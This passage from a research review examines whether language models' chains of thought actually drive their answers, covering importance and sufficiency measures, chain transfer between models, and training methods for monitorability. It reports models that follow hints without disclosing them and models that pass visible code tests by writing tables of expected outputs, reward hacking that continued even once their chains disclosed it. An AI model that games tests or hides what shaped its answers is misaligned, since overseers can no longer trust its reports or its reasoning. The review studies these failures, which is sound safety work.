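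Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the three kinds of data and got largely similar results, but they acknowledge that the model's unknown earlier training makes the comparison less clean. They conclude that chains of thought don't have to mean anything to a reader, which is weaker than saying they never do. For safety-critical uses, they recommend checking the solution independently instead of relying on the chain. A maze solution can be checked this way, but many tasks where people want to read the chain have no such checker.

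### Measuring importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two measures that work on ordinary text. The first, causal importance, cuts the chain after each token and forces an answer. Let p_k be the probability that the model then gives the same answer as it does after the full chain of T tokens. The measure is

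importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal. Measured in bits, it is at most one.

In a simplified example with four equally spaced cuts, suppose the answer's probability is 0.1 at the first three and 0.9 at the last. The divergences are then 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 and 0, and the importance is about 0.40. If the probability is 0.9 at every cut, the importance is zero, because the model's answer was already set before it wrote the chain.

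A high score shows that the model did not settle on its answer early, but it does not show that the argument produced the answer. A model could fill its chain with padding and then write down a guess, and the chain would still score well because the guess would become likely only once it was written.

The second measure, sufficiency, uses another model as a verifier:

1. Delete the final answer wherever it appears in the chain.
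2. Have the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, answer from the chain alone.
3. Have it answer again from the chain and the question together.
4. Score the chain 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

The agreed answer can be wrong, and the verifier doesn't check individual steps, so a chain with a high score may still not be checkable. A low score is more informative because it means the chain depends on the question to fill its gaps.

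Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, importance was below 0.1 on 18. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

To find out whether the chains had helped, they trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model scored about 5 points higher when trained without a chain. On the other tasks, it scored 18 points higher when trained with one. The low scores therefore seem to come largely from tasks the model could learn to solve without a chain. This fits the earlier evidence that models determine the answer before writing the chain when a question is easy for them.

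Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they trained the model before reward training on chains written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed. With 64 of these chains, importance reached about 0.4 by the end of reward training, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1.

The other remedy rewarded importance or sufficiency in addition to a right answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both without reducing accuracy. A model might raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the chain, so the researchers also scored the chains after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. Rewarding importance has a different weakness, because a model could raise that score by getting worse at answering when interrupted, without using its written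 steps any more than before.

### A study that found a stronger link

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) concluded that rewarding right answers strengthens the causal connection between chain and answer. They tested each model in two ways. They replaced its reasoning steps with random ones, and separately they added a remark to the question suggesting a wrong answer. They measured each effect as

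relative effect = (fall in accuracy) / (largest possible fall)

DeepSeek-R1 got 99% of three-digit multiplications right with its own steps and 65.2% with random ones, a relative drop of 34%. The researchers call a model's reasoning on a task ideal if random steps significantly lower its accuracy and a misleading remark doesn't.

The table shows the average effects over six tasks for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, before and after 2,000 steps of GRPO.

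| Model | Effect of random steps | Effect of a misleading remark | Ideal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, before | 61.2% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Instruction-tuned, after | 58.7% | 5.5% | 4 |
| Base, before | 41.2% | 56.0% | 0 |
| Base, after | 64.9% | 15.4% | 2 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the number of ideal tasks rose even though the answer depended slightly less on the chain. Most of the change came from greater resistance to misleading remarks, and some came from the significance threshold. On LogiQA, the effect of random steps barely changed, from 27.3% to 27.7%. The effect of the misleading remark fell from 3.1% to 1.9%, so it was no longer significant and the task counted as "ideal".

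The base model's results support the conclusion better because its answers did come to depend more on the chain, but nearly all of the increase came from arithmetic. The effect of random steps rose from 5% to 98% on addition, while the average across the three logic tasks rose only from 38% to 41%.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Fu, Bao and colleagues trained on maths problems, where written steps are useful, while most of the puzzles on which Yu and colleagues found near-zero scores lie outside mathematics. Yu and colleagues also found that the chain's importance at the end of training tended to be higher on tasks where it had started higher. Rewarding right answers seems to preserve or increase a model's reliance on its chain where the chain helps, and to do little to encourage that reliance elsewhere.

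Monitorability is how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour from its chain. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) links gains in monitorability during this kind of training to responses becoming more uniform. Where monitorability was high, the answer often attended less to the chain and more to the prompt. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but this pattern suggests that chains can become easier to read without the answer depending on them more.

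### Giving one model's chain to another

If a chain contains real reasoning, another model should be able to use it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models write chains for four weaker ones. Given a complete chain, the weaker models scored on average within 0.2 points of the stronger ones on AIME problems. Without the chains, the weaker models had solved 16% to 46% of the problems, while the stronger models had solved 70% to 84%.

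That may not be a transfer of reasoning, because a complete chain usually states the answer and a weaker model can copy it. To distinguish copying from transfer, Cheng and colleagues cut each chain into ten parts and gave the weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the weaker models had to answer at once, and in the other they could continue reasoning from where the text stopped.

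They also identified the first part where the correct answer appeared. They call this answer leakage, although the stronger model may have properly worked out the answer by then. The analysis covered problems that the stronger model solved and the weaker model solved at least once.

When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the chain they were given. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. So the same chains helped mostly by supplying the answer in the first condition and mostly by supplying a useful start in the second. A researcher who didn't check where the answer appeared would credit the reasoning in both cases.

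The dividing line is approximate. On AIME, a program searched the whole chain for the correct number, but a number such as 12 can appear in a calculation long before the model has worked out the answer. This would make some answers look copied when they weren't. Conversely, a weaker model that could already solve the problem without the chain would count as succeeding before the answer appeared.

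To address the second problem, Cheng and colleagues analyzed only cases where the weaker model failed without a chain but succeeded with a partial chain that did not yet contain the answer. Another model classified 235 of the 494 partial chains as offering a way to approach the problem, 234 as offering concrete progress such as a derived equation, and 25 as mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is a rough estimate.

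The results differed on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 64.4% of the weaker models' first correct answers came before the answer appeared, even when the models had to answer immediately. Much of this probably reflects what they already knew. On logic puzzles with many-part answers, the weaker models typically needed to see 83% of the parts to answer immediately, but only 38% if they could continue reasoning.

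Agreement among several readers doesn't solve the problem. When all four weaker models gave the same answer to an AIME problem at two consecutive points, the chain had already stated the correct answer in 91.7% of cases, so their agreement mostly showed that they had read the same number.

Successful transfer shows that the chain is useful to the weaker models, however the stronger model produced it. A chain that the stronger model wrote by working backwards from an answer it already had could help them just as much.

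### Making the answer pass through the chain

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to change what a model relies on during training. They treat reasoning as information passing from the prompt to the chain and from the chain to the answer. A shortcut occurs when information goes from the prompt straight to the answer. They require three properties of a faithful chain:

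- **Sufficiency:** the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- **Completeness:** once one has the chain, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can have any of these properties without the others. For example, an accurate account written after the model has settled on the answer may be sufficient and complete but not necessary.

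The researchers estimate completeness and necessity by calculating how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each token's internal representation. The prompt's share of the total response indicates how much the model uses the shortcut, and the chain's share indicates how much it uses the chain. The researchers already knew which of two models tended to acknowledge hints more, and these measures ranked the two correctly. Another measure, which removes the whole chain and compares the predicted answers, ranked them in the wrong order. This validation is limited because it covers only two models.

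Their training methods leave the reward unchanged but change how the model learns from it. One blocks direct connections from answer tokens to prompt tokens during model updates. Another, called CoT Gradient, lets only positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the update.

The experiments used arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a small model to follow the hint, usually without writing the hinted number in its chain of thought. With all the new methods, the model wrote the number much more often. Writing the number doesn't always disclose use of the hint, since a model that works out the answer properly will also write it when the hint is right. The better evidence is that CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong.

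In another task, models had to repair faulty code and received a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to write tables of the expected outputs, and passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, their chains of thought almost never mentioned the tables. Three of the four new methods made the models disclose the tables much more often, but the models kept cheating.

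The same happened with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on maths without hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, the model trained with CoT Gradient followed them about as often as the one trained ordinarily, but its chain reflected the hint more often. The methods thus encourage a model to base its answer on the chain, but they don't guarantee that the steps come from the problem. A model that copies a hint into its chain and then uses it to answer can satisfy all three properties.

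### Rewarding chains that are informative

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues change the reward instead. For each question x, the model writes several chains, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain z with output o is

reward = (1 / length of o) × [log P(o | x, z) − log (average of P(o | x, z′) over all the chains z′)]

Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log₂(0.8 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. If every chain makes the output equally likely, the reward is zero.

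The method gives no extra credit for informativeness above a threshold, so training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow a given chain, which discourages the model from developing a private code.

One experiment started with a GPT-OSS-120B model that had been trained to write shorter chains. After this training, a judge model's rating of how complete and readable the chains were had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on GPQA-Diamond. The new reward recovered 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the drop in rating.

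To test whether the answers also depended more on the chains, they sampled continuations before and after each span of reasoning. They counted a span as consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The share of chains with at least one such span rose from 37.4% to 41.9% in the shortened model and from 41.9% to 45.5% in the original one, but the 95% intervals overlap heavily in both cases. The original model's chains also grew from 71 to 115 sentences, giving each more chances to contain a consequential span. The evidence that answers depended more on the chains is much weaker than the evidence that readability improved.

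Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, object that such a reward can also encourage information unrelated to what a monitor is looking for. They instead trained models to describe how a hint or other added information affected them, and found that success is hard to measure. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 40% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with it. Of every 100 such answers with the hint, at least 50 occurred because of it. Suppose a monitor reports the hint's influence in 60 of the 100. If the hint caused exactly 50, the monitor may have caught all 50 and wrongly flagged 10 others, or caught only 10 and wrongly flagged 50 others, so its detection rate could be as high as 100% or as low as 20%.

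They therefore score each model using both limits. Training generally improved both scores, but in one test with Qwen3.5-4B, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.5 points while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.2.

### Steps that name their premises

A program can also check an argument directly if it knows what each step relies on. Yu and colleagues point to VeriCoT, Feng and colleagues' 2025 method, which translates a chain's steps into formal statements and uses logic to find unsupported or inconsistent ones. In an invented example of such a check, an office requires two signatures on every invoice above €500. Invoice 12 is for €620 and has one signature, and the question is whether the office can pay it.

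| Label | Statement | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Every invoice above €500 needs two signatures. | the question |
| Q2 | Invoice 12 is for €620. | the question |
| Q3 | Invoice 12 has one signature. | the question |
| S1 | Invoice 12 needs two signatures. | Q1, Q2 |
| S2 | Invoice 12 lacks a signature it needs. | Q3, S1 |
| S3 | The office can't pay invoice 12. | S2 |

For each step, the program looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the step is false. It finds none for S1, because 620 is more than 500, and none for S2, because one is less than two. S3 fails because nothing in the question rules out paying an invoice first and collecting the second signature later. The argument needs another premise, that the office pays only invoices with all the required signatures. If the question includes that rule, S3 passes too.

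This catches gaps that a person might miss. It also prevents circular arguments, because a step can cite only the question and earlier steps as premises. The result still depends on an accurate translation. For example, a program that turned "above €500" into "above €700" would reject S1 for the wrong reason.

The model may not have found the premises in the order it wrote them. Suppose the question includes the missing rule about payment, so that every step passes. A model that got the answer "no" from a hint could look for rules that support it, find this one and Q1, and write the same argument. The program would accept it, just as a correctness filter accepts answer-conditioned chains. This check is enough to establish whether the office can pay invoice 12, but not to predict whether the model will apply the rule to the next invoice if someone suggests a different answer.

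The model may also not have used the premises it names. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) describes a method that estimates how strongly each part of a chain affects the probability of what follows. Comparing those estimates with the named premises could reveal a step that cites S1 but barely depends on it.

Two changes to the example would test the model's reasoning more directly. Changing S1 to "Invoice 12 needs one signature" and letting the model continue would test whether its answer depends on that step. Changing the hint from "no" to "yes" would test whether the steps depend on the hint. If the model then wrote that invoice 12 has two signatures, the hint would be influencing its steps, and it might have influenced the original steps too, even though the program accepted every line.
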